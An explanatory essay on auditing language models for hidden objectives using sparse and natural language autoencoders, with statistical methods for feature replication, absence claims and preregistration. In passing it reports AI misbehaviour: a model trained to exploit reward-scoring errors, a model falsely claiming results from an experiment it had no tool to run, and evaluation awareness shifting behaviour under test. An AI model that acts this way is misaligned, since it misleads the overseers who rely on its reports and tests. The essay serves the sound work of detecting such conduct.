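In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores answers during training, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate it. Three teams uncovered the objective, using techniques that included SAEs, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and searches of the training data. The organisers could check the teams' conclusions because they knew the right answer, but someone auditing an ordinary model has no known answer to check against.

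Anthropic also examines the internals of its models before release and describes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany the models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its recognition that someone is testing it, and measured how its behaviour changed. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried in its alignment assessment.

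*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic used an SAE on one layer of one snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and researchers used gradients to find which ones affected the output. Gradients are evidence that a feature has an effect, but they can't show whether its label is right or whether it would appear in another training run.

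Anthropic had already used another tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An NLA describes an activation in ordinary sentences, whereas SAE outputs are complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* points out. One copy of the language model turns the activation into text, a second copy turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction.

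Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator using an NLA to read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one, the model reported that its new strategy for a browser game won "decisively" in its runs, while the NLA described the model as inventing the experiment. We can confirm this without the NLA, because the model had no tool for running code. In another, the NLA described a conversation with a distressed user as a graded exercise. This description is much harder to check against the transcript, because the model's visible reasoning considered that this might be a test only briefly and much later.

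People reviewed these findings, but Anthropic doesn't report checking them with a separately trained NLA. The activations also came from an early snapshot, so applying the findings to the released model assumes that later training didn't change the relevant states.

A second natural language autoencoder (NLA) would be a useful check, because good reconstruction guarantees little for NLAs too. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports on NLAs that started from entirely implausible guesses about a small Qwen model's thoughts. Although 99.3% of these NLAs' statements were implausible, they reconstructed activations nearly as well as NLAs that had started from plausible guesses.

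*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) supports its case studies with other interpretability methods and with changes to the prompts. This is stronger evidence than agreement from a similar tool. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions, much as two SAEs may agree because they share starting weights.

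### Doubts about practical value

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differ from the training examples. Linear probes did better. These are classifiers that use a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and they take very little compute to train. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

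Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. SAEs at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. The paper did not rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere.

These results bear most on audits that look for a known concept. An auditor with labelled examples of harmful requests should train a probe, and should use an SAE feature only if it does better. A probe with the usual penalty on large weights also has a single best solution for a given set of examples, so the seed doesn't matter. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for has no examples to label, but can use an SAE to find candidate concepts, which may be why Anthropic kept using SAE features after DeepMind's result. The auditor can then collect examples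 of a candidate concept and train a probe on them.

### Four claims that an audit might make

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature tracks a concept | new text, a null baseline and a comparison with a linear probe |
| Changing the feature changes behaviour | interventions, with other features as controls |
| The feature means the same after further training | the old explanation predicts its activity in the new model |
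| The model has no feature of this kind | a search that has proved able to find such features |

People often use evidence for one claim to support another. Auditors can't infer what an intervention will do from how a feature behaves on ordinary text. Guo and colleagues evaluated groups of at most eleven prompts, so the activations within a group could differ in at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those dimensions, so the prompts gave almost no information about its effect.

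Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The increase reflects a difference between the models only if the tools measure both in the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes what the model does. The frequency of the awareness doesn't provide that estimate, but suppressing it and rerunning the scenarios might.

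### Why absence is the hardest claim

Suppose an auditor wants to report that a model has no feature for concealing its goals. If the feature exists but has only a 5% chance of appearing in any one run, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in any of ten runs. She would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 299 if the chance per run were 1%.

Rare features tend to replicate worst, and they are often the ones an audit needs to find, since ordinary testing would probably catch a dangerous behaviour that happened all the time. The type of SAE an auditor uses may also never learn some features, however many seeds she tries. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four SAE types missed more than 90% of the known features. Even if the SAE learns the feature, its automated explanation might be something harmless-sounding, such as "business negotiations",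 and the auditor would pass over it.

The auditor could instead measure how often her search finds hidden behaviours that are present. Researchers might train 20 copies of the model, each with a different hidden behaviour as rare as the one they fear, and run the whole search on each without knowing what to look for. If the search found all 20, they could be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of such behaviours. If the auditor had put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 10%, she could then lower it to about 1.5% if the search found nothing in the original model. With only the ten runs above, which find the feature 40% of the time, she could lower it only to about 6%.

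The auditing game and the deliberately misaligned model on which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs are small steps in this direction. But a behaviour planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. An auditor can therefore report that a search with a known success rate on planted behaviours found nothing, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model lacks the behaviours the auditor was looking for.

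### A feature labelled "deception"

Suppose an auditor finds a feature in one SAE that is active on passages where someone misleads someone else, and its automated explanation is "deception". She saves the feature and trains nine more SAEs with new seeds.

If a feature has probability p of reappearing in each training run, the chance that nine runs all lack a match is (1 − p)⁹. This equals 5% when p is about 0.28, so after nine misses we can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.28. We can report that the feature seldom recurs, though it may still be useful. Nine matches out of nine would show only that p is above about 0.72, with the same confidence. Showing that p is at least 0.95, the usual standard for a stable feature, requires 59 matches out of 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one run missed, it would require 92 matches out of 93.

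The original run doesn't count, because she chose the feature for appearing in it. She also has to choose the feature before she sees the matches. If she checked 20 features, each with a probability of p = 0.7 of reappearing in any given run, and they reappeared independently of one another, there would be a 56% chance that at least one matched in all nine runs.

Some misses may be due to comparing only decoder vectors. In their physics networks, Patil and colleagues found that matched decoder vectors from different seeds had an average cosine of about 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for random dictionaries. Yet each feature's activations correlated at 0.81–0.86 with those of its best counterpart. The networks' activity occupied only a few effective dimensions, so many different sets of directions could produce the same activations. With so few dimensions and 512 features to choose from, chance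 could also produce high correlations, and Patil and colleagues give no random baseline for the activation correlations. The auditor should compare activations as well before she reports nine misses.

A run without a matching feature may represent the same information with several features. To check, the auditor takes the ten features of that run's SAE that are most active on the deception passages, and measures what fraction of the original decoder vector's squared length lies in the span of their decoder vectors. She shouldn't use the whole dictionary, because its span would contain the entire vector.

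In a layer with 768 dimensions, ten random directions capture about 1.3% of a given direction's squared length. The auditor selects the ten features by activity because picking the ten with the highest cosines out of 16,384 would give about 15% by chance alone. If the ten features captured 80%, she could report that the other run contains this direction but divides it among several features. If they captured only about 1.3%, those features wouldn't account for the direction, and she could report only that she had found it in one SAE.

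**Null baseline.** She then repeats the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If a feature in this copy separates the same passages almost as well, words such as "lie" and "pretend" may be enough to activate it. In that case she can report a pattern in the text, but not a concept the model has learned. If the best feature in the random copy does much worse, training has contributed something, although that could be a better representation of those words.

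The auditor should also test the feature on held-out passages, which nobody used to train the SAE or write the feature's explanation. These should include honest text about lying, such as a judge's summary of a fraud case, and lies that contain none of the usual vocabulary of deception. If the feature is active on the judge's summary, it tracks deception as a topic, and the auditor should change the label.

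Suppose the feature passes and is active on 90% of the model's deceptive replies and 2% of its honest ones. The auditor can report those rates for this kind of text, but the feature could still be a poor alarm. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 replies will produce 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4% of the alarms will be correct.

**Intervention.** Finally, she removes the feature while the model works through scenarios in which it normally misleads the user 40% of the time, and the rate falls to 15%. She needs controls, because removing almost anything could disturb a model. For their controls, Patil and colleagues used features whose removal changed the network's output by the same overall amount. When they removed a feature that followed a physical quantity, 48–49% of the change fell in the 20% of points where that quantity was largest, compared with 21–26%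 for the controls.

If the rate of misleading replies stays near 40% under the auditor's controls, she can report that this feature contributes to those replies in these scenarios. If the controls also lower the rate to 15%, she has no evidence that the effect is specific to this feature. If removing the feature changes nothing, she can still report that it tracks deception, since other features may be enough to produce the misleading replies without it.

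If the feature passes the tests on text and behaviour but has no match in the nine other runs, the auditor can still use it to monitor or steer this model within the limits she has measured. She shouldn't describe it as the model's only representation of deception or expect to find it again in the next SAE.

### Fixing the thresholds in advance

These tests leave the auditor many choices, including the cosine threshold, the number of features in the subspace check and the scenarios for the intervention. If she makes these choices after seeing the results, she may end up with the combination that supports her label, as Guilford's rotations supported his theory. Preregistration prevents this by recording the choices beforehand.

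Patil and colleagues wrote their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code. Before training any network on the three test equations, they stored a timestamped record with a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The code then scored the results automatically. To count as represented in a layer, a quantity needed an R² at least 0.05 above the 95th percentile of the comparison networks. A prediction held if at least two-thirds of its items passed.

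All five predictions held, with 23 of 24 items passing. In one version of the Burgers equation, the R² for the diffusion term was 0.991, while 95% of the comparison networks stayed below 0.149. One prediction was that the R² for the size of the solution, which almost any network represents, would not exceed that of the comparison networks by the required margin. A method that found every concept in every trained network would have failed that test. An auditor could similarly predict that removing a feature for French text won't make the model more honest.

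Some of their other advance predictions failed. They had expected that removing a feature aligned with a physical concept would make the network violate its equation more than removing a control feature would. This held weakly for one equation, and the opposite held for another. Readers of an audit need to see such failures to know how many attempts it took to get a success.

The PhysSAE procedure would still be lenient for a safety audit. A six-item prediction could pass even if two items failed, and the people who made the predictions had also developed the analysis. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that an independent replication would be more convincing.

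Auditors have to find a feature before they can preregister a test of it. They can explore one SAE and half of the transcripts, write down what they expect, and then test those predictions on SAEs trained with new seeds and on the other half of the transcripts. Anthropic's NLA investigation of Mythos 5.1 resembles the exploratory stage. Reading flagged transcripts is a good way to find leads, but it can't show how common a behaviour is.

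### The cost of more runs

The whole PhysSAE study took about three and a half hours on one graphics card. Work on language models takes far more compute, but the total grows more slowly than the number of seeds because all the SAEs can train on the same activations.

A rough estimate for Llama 3 8B is that running the model up to its middle layer takes about 8 billion operations per token, and training an SAE with 131,072 features takes about 6.4 billion. Training ten SAEs on the same activations therefore takes about five times as much compute as training one, and training sixty takes about 27 times as much. With much larger dictionaries, SAE training takes up most of the compute, so sharing activations saves little.

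The same runs can be used to test every feature in the dictionary. An auditor who cares about only one feature can often stop early, because a single miss rules out 59 matches out of 59. If the feature's reappearance probability is 0.75, the average that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2, the first miss will come on average in the fourth new run.

An auditor who has already saved a feature should start with held-out text and interventions, because they test that feature directly and need no new SAE. Additional seeds matter more when she expects to find the feature again or wants to claim that other features are absent. Even for claims of absence, planting a few behaviours would probably teach her more than a fiftieth seed, because it can reveal kinds of features that her SAEs never learn.
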